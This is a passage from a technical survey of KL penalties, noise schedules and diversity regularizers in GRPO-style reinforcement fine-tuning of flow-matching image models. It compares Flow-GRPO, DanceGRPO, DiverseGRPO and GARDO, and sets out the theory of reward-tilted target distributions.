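| Timestep | Weight with Flow-GRPO's noise (a = 0.7) | Weight with DanceGRPO's noise (ε = 0.3) |
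|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 (early) | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| t = 0.1 (late) | 1.42 | 0.44 |

The KL term in Flow-GRPO penalizes the same change in velocity about 80 times as much at t = 0.1, late in sampling, as at t = 0.9, early in sampling. It therefore constrains fine detail more than layout. This should help against reward hacking through texture, such as noise or over-sharpening. It should help less with diversity, because different seeds lead to different compositions during the early steps.

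The reward gradient is also larger at late steps, but only by a factor of nine. Relative to that gradient, the KL term is therefore about nine times weaker at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1. With DanceGRPO's constant noise, the KL weight only doubles along the path, so a KL term there would restrain layout and detail much more evenly.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the KL term. They set β to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore, aiming to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. In the table, the task score comes from each reward's own test prompts, and the other scores come from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

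| Training reward | KL term | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

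On the two rule-based rewards, the KL term preserved nearly all of the image quality and barely lowered the final task score. On PickScore, training without the KL term did not lower the quality scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap between those scores and PickScore, but the images lost their variety across seeds.

Their sample images show more variety with the KL term, which is a little surprising given its small weight on early steps. This may be because the same network handles every timestep, so restraining it late in the path also limits how much it can change early on. The KL term may preserve diversity only partially, since one recovered about a third of the lost DINO Vendi score in Tan and colleagues' FLUX experiments. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs for certain prompts.

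### Whether early stopping would do the same

Stopping training sooner is another way to limit the damage, and it takes less compute than the KL term. If the KL term only slowed training, a run without it would produce images of the same quality when stopped at the same reward.

Liu and colleagues argue that the KL term does more than this. Their runs with it maintain image quality and reach about the same reward as runs without it, but take longer to train. They show the extra training time in learning curves but don't give a single number for it.

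The GenEval result supports the claim: the runs with and without KL both scored 0.95, but the run without KL scored 1.24 lower on DeQA. Stopping that run earlier might have preserved some quality, but if it had only just reached 0.95, its GenEval score would have been lower.

GenEval scores cannot rise above 1, so a run without KL could stay near 0.95 for hundreds of updates while its images kept getting worse. Comparing the first checkpoint from each run to reach 0.95 would be fairest, but the table of final results does not show how long either run had been at that score.

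### Why DanceGRPO leaves the penalty out

Xue and colleagues omit the KL term from DanceGRPO because they saw little difference in performance without it. They don't publish scores for that comparison or give the β they tried. Their appendix, however, shows different seeds producing similar images after training.

These findings can be reconciled if "performance" means reward. In Flow-GRPO's experiments, removing the KL term also barely changed the task scores, but it reduced image quality on the rule-based rewards and diversity on PickScore. DanceGRPO's main image experiments used preference and similarity scores, so a comparison of reward curves could easily have missed a loss of diversity like the one Flow-GRPO reported on PickScore.

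Other differences may also have contributed. DanceGRPO's FLUX samples end at iteration 300, perhaps before the lack of a KL term had its full effect. A very small β would have made little difference anyway. Adding CLIP score to HPS also prevented some of the damage that a KL term might have limited. Without diversity measurements from a DanceGRPO run that includes the KL term, it is impossible to tell whether the penalty would have kept images from different seeds distinct.

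### A stronger constraint on early steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, try to correct the imbalance in the KL weight. They first used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, to measure how alike images are when they share part of their sampling path. The first third of the sampling steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity, but the KL term is weakest there.

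Their replacement penalizes the distance between the two models' means without dividing by the variance:

½‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² for the first four steps, and zero afterwards

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and ten equal steps, this gives a velocity difference the same weight, 0.0078, at every penalized timestep. That is less than the KL weight of 0.018 at t = 0.9, so removing the variance does not by itself strengthen the early constraint, although the paper claims it does. The constraint's strength depends on the penalty's coefficient. The emphasis on early steps comes from dropping the penalty at later steps, which leaves the model free to refine detail.

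The second part of the method changes the reward. The paper describes training as a competition between kinds of picture, where w_k is the share of kind k and r_k is its average reward:

dw_k/dt = w_k·(r_k − average reward)

If one kind of image keeps even a slightly higher average reward than the others, the model eventually generates only that kind. To counteract this, DiverseGRPO clusters the images for each prompt by DreamSim distance and adds a bonus of 0.7 × √(N/n_k) to each image's reward, where N is the number of images for the prompt and n_k is the size of the image's cluster.

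Suppose the clusters match two kinds of picture and the first scores 0.1 higher on the original reward. Without the bonus, the first kind replaces the second. With it, the two kinds get the same total reward when the first makes up about 55% of the pictures, because the second kind is rarer and so its bonus is 0.1 larger.

However, the bonus could outweigh differences in quality unless the code rescales one of the terms. In a group of 24 images with clusters of 20 and 4, each image in the smaller cluster gets 0.95 more than each image in the larger one, while the average PickScore the paper reports is about 0.88 on its scale. The clustering method also divides the images into a fixed number of clusters even when they are nearly identical, and a malformed image can get a large bonus because it is unlike the others.

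In the results below, a higher DreamSim distance means more diversity. The first number in each pair is for Flow-GRPO and the second is for DiverseGRPO.

| Model and training reward | DreamSim distance | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 / 0.152 | 0.881 / 0.884 | 1.365 / 1.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 / 0.158 | 0.875 / 0.878 | 1.350 / 1.396 |
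| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 / 0.185 | 0.845 / 0.846 | 1.304 / 1.324 |

Diversity rose by 14% to 19% with no loss of measured quality. (The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes the paper's 13% to 18% increase as a rise in Vendi score, but the paper measures it with DreamSim.) In an ablation, the early-step penalty increased diversity by itself, and the bonus increased it further.

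The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL term. Liu, Huang and colleagues left it out because it slowed the improvement in quality too much for a direct comparison. Their results therefore show that the combined method is better than no tie to the original model, but not that an early-step penalty is better than an ordinary KL term. The gain measured with DreamSim may also be inflated, because DreamSim supplies the distances for the bonus. In the first experiment, the distance between the trained model's images and the original model's, measured by FID, fell from 56.2 to 43.1. FID does not depend on DreamSim, but here it measures closeness to the original model, which the penalty directly encourages.

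### Penalizing only suspicious images

The ordinary KL penalty applies to every image, including those whose high scores are justified. *GARDO*, whose definition of a hackable reward appeared earlier, applies it only to images whose proxy reward seems too high.

He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch. They define an image's uncertainty as its win rate within the batch on the proxy reward minus its average win rate on two auxiliary scores, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. For example, an image of a sign with perfect lettering on a noisy background might beat 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary scores, giving an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

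The gate can detect only flaws that lower the auxiliary scores. In Hong and colleagues' test, both scores were often higher for the malformed picture, so duplicated limbs and similar artifacts could escape the penalty.

He and colleagues also refresh the reference model. When the KL divergence exceeds a threshold, or after a set number of updates, the current model becomes the new reference. This stops an outdated reference from holding back training, but it removes the limit on total drift. If the model has already learned to exploit the reward, the penalty will then keep it close to that behaviour.

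A third component encourages diversity by changing the advantages:

A_i becomes A_i·d_i if A_i is positive, and stays the same otherwise

Here d_i is the cosine distance from image i to its nearest neighbour in the group, computed from features of the vision network DINOv3. An unusual image gets no benefit unless its reward is also above the group average, which avoids one of the weaknesses of DiverseGRPO's bonus.

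The formula mostly shrinks the advantages of diverse images, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying them. The average distance between the untrained model's images is about 0.22, and the distance to the nearest neighbour is usually smaller. Unless the code rescales d_i, most positive advantages shrink to less than a quarter of their size, while negative ones stay the same. The method then works largely by discounting near-duplicates, and it gives more weight to avoiding bad images than to reinforcing good ones.

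These results are from tests of GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. Diversity is the average cosine distance between images, multiplied by 100.

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
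| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalized GRPO with much higher quality scores. Its diversity exceeded the untrained model's, though the diversity measure probably uses the same kind of features as the training signal. ImageReward is not fully independent either, since it helps decide which images to penalize. HPSv3 is a better test, and there GARDO recovered most of what unpenalized GRPO lost but still scored below the untrained model.

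Removing the division by the group's standard deviation helped a little by itself, but much less than either penalty did. The improvement fits the earlier concern that the division amplifies meaningless differences between similar images.

The text-rendering experiment gives some sign that GARDO slows the decline in HPSv3 and diversity but does not stop it. Between 600 and 1,400 training steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These declines are small, and GRPO without a penalty had already fallen to 8.11 on HPSv3 and 18.15 on diversity by step 600.

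The table does not show that GARDO produces better images than an ordinary KL term at the same reward. The run with β = 0.01 had the highest HPSv3 score, but its GenEval score had reached only 0.81. In the Flow-GRPO paper, a run with β = 0.04 eventually reached a GenEval score of 0.95 and finished 0.16 above the untrained model on ImageReward, compared with 0.12 for GARDO. The comparison is rough because the two papers' evaluations may differ, but GARDO's main advantage seems to be speed.

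He and colleagues also trained models to draw one to nine objects and tested them on ten and eleven. All the runs had 2,000 steps.

| Method | Accuracy on the trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

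A strong KL term clearly slowed learning. The run with β = 0.01 scored much lower on the trained task than the run with no KL penalty, but it did almost as well on unfamiliar, larger numbers of objects.

### Ties to data and to particular directions

The KL term compares the trained and original models' velocities only at noisy images that the trained model produces. If the trained model stops making a certain kind of picture, training no longer includes the noisy images that lead to it, so the KL term gives no direct signal for making that kind of picture again.

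Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, tie the model to data instead. Their method combines the reward with the ordinary diffusion training loss. For a flow-matching model, the corresponding objective is

average reward − λ·E‖(x_1 − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where x_0 is an example from a dataset, x_1 is noise, x_t is their blend and λ sets the strength of the tie. Because the examples come from the dataset, a kind of picture continues to contribute to the loss even if the model has stopped generating it. The choice of data then matters a great deal. A varied set of good images would encourage variety, while a narrow set could make the model less diverse.

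The published experiments are on video, and NVIDIA used the method in its video model Cosmos-Predict2.5. Ye and colleagues compared training from the pretrained model with training from a version already fine-tuned on examples. Both runs reached similarly high rewards, with diffusion losses of 0.119 and 0.121. This suggests that the separate fine-tuning stage may be unnecessary, because the data term already has a similar effect. But both runs used the data term, so the comparison does not measure how much that term reduces reward hacking or preserves diversity.

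The KL term also measures how far the model moves but not whether the movement is useful. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models with Conditional Contrast Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty that depends on the direction of movement. The penalty builds on classifier-free guidance, which pushes each prediction further toward the prompt. In Z-Image before RL training, adding guidance at a scale of 5 raised GenEval from 0.258 to 0.667 and DeQA from 3.02 to 3.92. A change in that direction can therefore improve an image greatly, but an ordinary KL term would penalize it as heavily as a harmful change of the same size. The method tries to preserve the part of each update that follows this direction.

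### Choosing β

The β values in these papers are useful starting points, but the same β can produce penalties of different strengths in different programs. The noise schedule changes the penalty's weight at each timestep, as the first table shows. If the code sums the squared difference over the coordinates of the compressed image instead of averaging it, the penalty also grows with image size. For an image with 65,536 coordinates, the sum is 65,536 times as large as the average.

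Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation also changes the balance between the reward and the KL term. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the division makes the reward's effect on the update five times as strong. Without the division, β = 0.01 restrains the model about as much as β = 0.05 would with it. The run with β = 0.01 in the GARDO comparison was therefore tied more strongly to the original model than its β suggests.

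A reasonable sweep would include β = 0 and several values spaced by factors of about three, such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The runs should share the same:

- starting model, prompts and reward
- noise schedule, number of sampling steps and group size
- learning rate, clip range and method of calculating advantages
- settings for evaluation, including the random seeds

Runs with different β should not be compared after the same number of training steps, because a stronger penalty usually slows the rise in reward. If every run stops after 2,000 steps, the one with the largest β may look best only because it has learned least. In the GARDO results, for example, the run with β = 0.01 scored 10.17 on HPSv3 and 0.81 on GenEval, while an equally long run with neither a KL term nor GARDO's changes scored 6.73 and 0.95. Some of the HPSv3 gap might have disappeared if the second run had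 stopped at a GenEval score of 0.81.

Each run should save checkpoints regularly and continue until it reaches a chosen reward or uses up the compute budget. The comparison then measures held-out quality and diversity across seeds at each run's first checkpoint to reach that reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* similarly groups its results by GenEval threshold. Repeating the best few settings with different training seeds would show whether the differences between them are larger than expected by chance.

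The checkpoints from the run with β = 0 also show how well early stopping works, because they can be used to measure how much quality and diversity the model has lost at each level of reward. A KL term is worth its extra training time only if it does better than those checkpoints at the same reward. Otherwise, stopping the unpenalized run early gives at least as good a result with less compute.

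## What distribution the training aims at, and whether it gets there

A sweep over β measures a model's reward and variety after a certain amount of training. Theory describes the end point, which is the best possible distribution of images for each β, but GRPO reaches it only under conditions that the usual settings don't meet.

### The two ideal targets

Without a KL term, training maximizes the average reward, so the optimal distribution contains only the highest-scoring images for the prompt. If one image scores higher than all others, collapsing to that image is optimal.

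A KL penalty on the finished images changes the problem to maximizing

J(p) = E_p[R] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The solution is the reward-tilted distribution

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β acts as a temperature. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the second formula for R and substituting it into the first gives

J(p) = β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*)

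The first term is the same for every p, and the second is largest, at zero, only when p equals p*.

Suppose the original model produces two kinds of image equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. The share of the higher-reward kind in the tilted distribution is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/β)), which Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) also derive for a mixture of two Gaussians in *Are we really tilting?*. At β = 0.1 the shares are 73% and 27%. At β = 0.01 they are 99.995% and 0.005%, so a model could match the tilted distribution exactly and still almost never produce the lower-reward kind.

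A run without a KL term may pass through similar distributions on its way to collapse. Tan and colleagues show that the target of each unclipped update is the old model's distribution multiplied by exp(advantage). If the group's standard deviation stayed at s, n exact updates would give a tilted distribution with temperature s/n. Stopping early would then have the same effect as a KL term. The Flow-GRPO experiments suggest that it doesn't, probably because real updates are inexact.

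### Why a penalty on paths gives a different result

GRPO's KL term compares sampling steps rather than distributions of finished images, which would be hard to calculate. The sum of these comparisons is the KL divergence between whole paths from noise to image. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, this is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images. The term also penalizes changes in how the sampler reaches an image, even if the images stay the same.

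In many reinforcement-learning problems, the distinction does not change the target distribution. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under a step-by-step KL penalty produces final outcomes that follow the tilted distribution. Image generators differ because each path begins with random noise that the model does not choose.

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, work out the consequence. Training can change which images a starting noise x_1 leads to, but it cannot make that starting noise more or less common. The penalized optimum therefore tilts the images from each start separately:

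p(x_0 | x_1) = p_ref(x_0 | x_1)·exp(R(x_0)/β) / Z(x_1)

Z(x_1) is the average of exp(R/β) over the images the original model makes from the start x_1. If Z(x_1) were the same for every start, the finished images would follow the tilted distribution. *WTF?!* (2026), which trains models to sample from reward-tilted distributions, identifies the factor 1/Z(x_1), in this notation, as the reason they generally do not.

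Suppose two starts are equally common and lead to the two kinds of image from before, with β = 0.1. Start A leads to the better kind 90% of the time and start B leads to it 10% of the time. Tilting each start separately raises these shares to 96% and 23%. The better kind then makes up 60% of all images, compared with 73% in the tilted distribution. Start B still supplies half of all images, even though most of its images are of the worse kind.

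When the sampler adds no fresh noise, each starting point x_1 leads to exactly one image x_0. Z(x_1) then equals exp(R(x_0)/β), so the two factors cancel and the penalized optimum is the original distribution, whatever the reward. This happens because the penalty formula from the previous section weights a change in velocity by a factor containing 1/σ_t², so the penalty for any change goes to infinity as the noise disappears.

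This bias probably does not cause the loss of diversity in GRPO runs, because in the example it holds the model closer to its original mixture. Dandapanthula and Boffi report an error in the same direction for reward guidance, which steers the sampler toward higher rewards without retraining the model. On a Gaussian target, noise schedules that retain information about the starting point move the mean too little and leave too much variance. The bias also applies only with a path penalty. Without one, as in DanceGRPO's default settings, nothing prevents the velocity field from carrying every starting point to the same picture.

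### The memoryless schedule

The bias disappears if the finished image is independent of the starting noise, because Z(x_1) is then the same for every start. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by adding a great deal of noise early in sampling and very little near the end. They call this the memoryless schedule. For a flow-matching model, in their time convention, its variance is 2(1 − t)/t. Their time runs from noise at 0 to the image at 1, so reversing it gives

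σ_t² = 2t/(1 − t), or σ_t = √2·√(t/(1 − t))

This is Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = √2 ≈ 1.41, but Flow-GRPO itself uses a = 0.7, which adds about a quarter as much variance. *DenseGRPO* (2026) gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as examples of the uniform noise levels used in GRPO methods, all well below √2.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also state a general condition for a sampler to forget its starting noise. Any a above zero satisfies it when the steps are infinitely small, because σ_t becomes infinite at t = 1, but the sampler forgets more slowly at lower values of a. With exact predictions, the correlation between the noise at t = 0.5 and the noise at t = 0.9 is 0.11 for a = √2 and 0.58 for a = 0.7. It is 0.96 for DanceGRPO's constant noise schedule, which does not satisfy the condition even with infinitely small steps.

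In practice, Flow-GRPO's ten steps leave the final image partly dependent on the starting noise. But raising a to √2 in the same sampler would produce too much noise, because its steps are large. By the calculation used earlier for a = 0.7, the step from t = 0.9 to 0.8 would end with a noise level of 1.36 instead of 0.80, and the last step would leave noise of 0.19 in the finished image. A memoryless GRPO run therefore needs smaller steps or a better update rule. The PRECISE sampler comes close, since its default η of 1.5 is near √2 and its first step replaces all the starting noise, but the PRECISE training runs used no KL term.

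Adjoint Matching, which is not a form of GRPO, samples with the memoryless schedule, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the finished image, and carries that gradient back along the path. The network then learns by regression to change its velocity in the direction of that gradient. The method requires a differentiable reward, so it would not work directly with an object detector or a count of correct letters.

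### Training with one sampler and generating with another

The memoryless schedule also ensures that the SDE and ODE samplers give the same distribution after training, which lower noise levels do not. A model trained with the SDE sampler usually generates its final images with the ODE sampler, on the assumption that the two distributions match. They match for the original model because its velocity also supplies the correct score, the direction toward more common noisy images. Reinforcement learning changes the velocity without enforcing this relationship.

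Under the memoryless schedule, the relationship holds at the optimum. Under this schedule, the original model's SDE sampler is the exact reverse of blending images with noise. The reward depends only on the finished image, so the optimal model changes how often each image appears but not which noisy images lead to it. Its noisy images are still blends of finished images and Gaussian noise, as they would be in a new flow-matching model trained on the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that no other schedule guarantees this for every sampler.

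A one-pixel example shows how much the schedule can matter. Suppose the original images follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the reward is proportional to the pixel's value. The tilted distribution then has the same shape but a higher mean. The table gives the shift in the mean as a multiple of the correct shift, assuming a path penalty, perfect optimization and infinitely small steps.

| Noise schedule in training | SDE sampler | ODE sampler |
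|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO's, ε = 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Flow-GRPO's, a = 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Memoryless, a = √2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With DanceGRPO's noise, the two samplers nearly agree, but the bias from the starting noise prevents most of the shift. With Flow-GRPO's noise, the SDE sampler reaches the target and the ODE sampler overshoots it by 61%. For schedules of this shape, the ODE result is 2/(1 + a²/2) times the target. The overshoot occurs because training compensates for the SDE sampler's score term, which keeps pulling pixels back toward the original mean. The ODE sampler has no such pull, so the compensation accumulates. Real images and rewards are far more complicated, and the mismatch between samplers could be smaller there or go the other way.

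Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the gap on text-to-image diffusion models. They trained with DDPO at several noise levels η. The level η = 1 is standard for diffusion models and is also the memoryless one. These are each model's scores on the reward it was trained on.

| Training reward | Noise level η | ODE sampler | SDE sampler |
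|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (0.32 before training) | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| PickScore (20.69 before training) | 1.0 | 21.11 | 21.28 |
| PickScore | 1.2 | 21.17 | 21.33 |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 21.10 | 21.36 |

The ODE sampler kept most of the improvement on ImageReward, but on PickScore the gap was between a third and two thirds of the ODE sampler's gain. The gap exists even at η = 1. This does not contradict the theorem, because DDPO's objective has no KL term and the runs may not have reached an optimum.

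Sheng and colleagues also prove that the gap is small for certain Gaussian models. This is compatible with the 61% overshoot because their proofs assume that training adjusts only one parameter, which shifts the distribution while keeping velocity and score consistent. Training a network is not restricted in this way. For general models, their bound on the distance between the two samplers' images grows with the noise level.

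Another option is to check the mismatch during training, as *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) does for robot controllers. When the SDE and ODE distributions differ by more than a threshold, the method pauses reinforcement learning and trains the velocity field by ordinary flow matching on the controller's own outputs. This is meant to make the velocity and score consistent again. The same procedure might work for images, but retraining a model on its own outputs would not bring back kinds of picture it has stopped producing.

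### How the standard deviation changes the temperature

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation s also changes the target. For one prompt, GRPO balances E[R]/s against β·KL. Multiplying both by s leaves the optimum where it is and gives

E[R] − (β·s)·KL

The effective temperature is therefore β·s. With β = 0.04 and s = 0.2, it is 0.008. If the images become more alike and s falls to 0.05, the temperature drops to 0.002. A reward difference of 0.01 between two equally common kinds of image would then produce shares of 99.3% and 0.7% instead of 78% and 22%.

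Because a lower temperature makes the images still more alike, this feedback can make the KL term ineffective. Suppose a large group contains two kinds of image with fixed rewards, and the original model draws them equally often. As the better kind takes over, s shrinks, which keeps the advantages large. The reward and the penalty then balance only if β is above about 1.5, however small the difference in reward. Published values are between 0.001 and 0.04. A finite group size limits the effect, because a group with only one kind of image gives no update, but with 24 images and β = 0.04 the worse kind would be extremely rare before the reward and penalty balanced. In practice, images of the same kind also differ in reward, which keeps s from shrinking to zero and weakens the effect.

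Whether this happens in Flow-GRPO depends on which standard deviation the code uses. Liu and colleagues define the advantage with the group's standard deviation, but *CANDOR* (2026) reports that their implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This fits the TempFlow-GRPO paper, which treats group-wise deviations as a change to the original. With a batch-wide deviation, every prompt in the batch has the same temperature, which changes little if only one prompt's images converge. The temperature falls only when rewards become more uniform across the batch.

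Runs with published values of β collapse less completely than these temperatures imply. They probably stop long before they reach the tilted distribution, which is the optimum. A few thousand updates may cover only part of the distance.

### Other departures from the ideal

Clipping has no effect if each batch is used for only one update, since every importance ratio is then 1. When a batch is used for several updates, clipping removes the reward gradient from some steps but leaves their KL penalty in place, which raises the effective temperature for those steps. If clipping affects disfavoured images more than favoured ones, as in the GRPO-Guard baselines, it may also change which distribution the training converges to.

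Using few sampling steps also moves Flow-GRPO's target, because the reward model scores ten-step images while users see 40-step ones.

Giving every step the same advantage misassigns credit within individual images, as *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) also describes. But over many images, a good early step leads to higher rewards more often than a bad one, so the errors average out. They still make the gradient noisier, so training needs more samples.

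The KL penalty has a less obvious flaw, because it penalizes each step only for that step's own deviation from the reference model. Suppose a noisy image can still become either of two kinds with equal probability, with rewards of 0.1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The optimal model would steer it to the better kind 73% of the time, for an average reward of 0.073. That steering incurs a KL penalty of 0.011, so the noisy image's value is 0.062. GRPO's advantage contains only the reward, so it credits the step that produced the noisy image with 0.073. Training therefore overvalues noisy images that need a lot of steering later.

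### Reward score matching

*Reward Score Matching* brings these methods together by describing what each one teaches the network. In its account, the ideal score at each timestep is the original model's score plus a correction that points toward noisy images with better prospects:

ideal score = s_ref + (1/β)·∇V

where V is the value of a noisy image, meaning the reward it can be expected to lead to. Many methods then minimize a loss of the form

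C_1·( ‖s_θ − (s_ref + γ·Ψ)‖² + C_2·‖s_θ − s_old‖² )

Here Ψ is an estimate of the ideal correction, and γ sets its strength at each timestep. C_1 weights the timesteps, and C_2 keeps the model close to the version that sampled the images. Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and CPS use the same kind of estimate, while Adjoint Matching uses a different kind.

GRPO estimates the correction by multiplying each image's reward by the fresh noise that helped to produce it, then averaging. If noise that brightens a pixel tends to come with higher rewards, the average points toward brighter pixels. The mathematical basis is Stein's identity, which for Gaussian noise z states that

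E[h(z)·z] = E[∇h(z)]

For example, if the reward is 0.5 + 0.1·z for a single noise value z, the average of reward times noise is 0.1, which is the slope. The estimate is correct on average but can vary widely, especially at late steps. Methods that differentiate the reward at a predicted clean image produce estimates that vary less but are badly biased at early steps, where the prediction is vague.

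The paper tests this on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians for which the ideal correction is known. The kind of estimate GRPO uses was unbiased but needed many more samples. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, reduced the error without extra computation. When computation was limited, scoring a rough prediction of the final image could be more accurate than completing the path and scoring the result, because the lower noise outweighed the bias.

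In this framework, weighting timesteps can also change the target. TempFlow-GRPO's noise weighting makes γ vary with the timestep, so under a KL term the model would learn a correction that is too strong at some steps and too weak at others. The weighting may still be worthwhile, since a noisy correction at a late step can do more harm than a weak one.

Two assumptions limit what the theory establishes about GRPO. The formula for the ideal score assumes a tilted distribution at every timestep, including t = 1, where the model cannot change the noise, so it is exact only if the initial noise has no influence on the reward. The proof that GRPO's estimate is unbiased uses the average future reward as the value and leaves out the penalty for future steering.

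Spending more of the sampling budget on early steps brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. The paper took the TempFlow-GRPO curve from a published figure instead of rerunning the method, so it could not compare how far the two models had moved from the original. It also acknowledges that the improved methods do not eliminate reward hacking.

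### Evidence that training reaches the target

The clearest positive test is a one-dimensional flow-matching model that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned. The trained model's distribution matched the tilted one when they used the memoryless schedule, but not when they used constant noise. They used small examples because the correct distribution can be calculated and plotted, which is impossible for photographs.

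*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) proves more generally that if a model's score on the KL-penalized path objective falls short of the optimum by g, the divergence between its images and the tilted distribution is at most g/β. For rewards between 0 and 1, its average reward is then at most √(g/(2β)) below that of the tilted distribution. With g = 0.01, this limit is 0.22 at β = 0.1 but 0.71 at β = 0.01, so the guarantee is weak at low temperatures. The result does not show that GRPO makes g small, and it compares the model with ideal paths whose starting noise has been reweighted. A sampler can match those paths only if its final image is independent of its starting noise.

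Dandapanthula and Boffi show that approximation alone can produce something that looks like reward hacking, using reward guidance that estimates a noisy image's eventual reward from a single possible outcome. On a Gaussian target with a simple quadratic reward, the tilt should reduce the variance to a third of its original value, but the method reduces it to 14%. The reward has no flaw to exploit, yet the images become too similar and can overshoot the value with the highest reward. The method also cannot favor one of two separate kinds of image when the reward is constant within each kind, because the reward then has no gradient. GRPO compares scores directly, so it can favor the higher-scoring kind as long as both appear in a group.

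None of these experiments tests whether a large image model trained with GRPO samples from its tilted distribution. A direct test would add a known bonus to the reward for one of two easily recognized kinds of picture, such as red cars but not blue ones. After training with a KL term, the change in the ratio of red to blue cars would give the effective temperature. Repeating the test with different noise schedules would show how much the starting noise matters.

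Reaching the tilted distribution would not guarantee diversity anyway, since at a low temperature the target itself has little. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* therefore changes the target. It adds a penalty that depends on the whole distribution of images, which gives a second tilted distribution:

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·exp((R(x) + λ·R_div(x; p*))/β)

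The extra reward R_div falls as similar images become more common. In the two-kinds example with a reward difference of 0.1, if R_div is minus the share of images of the same kind and λ = 0.1, the shares at β = 0.01 become about 89% and 11%, compared with 99.995% and 0.005% without R_div.

The published experiments apply this idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a forward-process method, which trains on finished images with noise added back. On GenEval and text rendering, diversity was up to 29% higher than in baselines with a tuned KL penalty at the same reward, and drift from the original model was equal or lower. One version rewards DreamSim diversity directly, so some improvement in DreamSim distance is expected. Another measures distances between compressed images without a vision network. It reached 0.95 on GenEval with 9% more diversity than the KL-penalized baseline, and training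 took 7% longer.

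## Training without a stochastic sampler or step probabilities

GRPO makes the sampler random mainly because it needs varied images from one start and a probability for each step. Forward-process methods need neither, because they learn from finished images:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with any sampler, including the usual ODE sampler.
2. Score the images.
3. Blend each one with fresh noise at some timestep, as in the model's original training.
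4. Train the network to predict the velocity from the blend, with a loss that depends on the image's reward.

The name comes from step 3, since researchers call the path from image to noise the forward process.

### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest version multiplies each image's flow-matching loss by a weight w that rises with the reward:

w(x_0)·‖(x_1 − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

This is reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal applied to robot control in 2007. A weighted average of velocities minimizes this loss, and it equals the velocity of a model whose images follow the old distribution multiplied by w. If w = exp(R/β), one exact round of training therefore gives the reward-tilted distribution.

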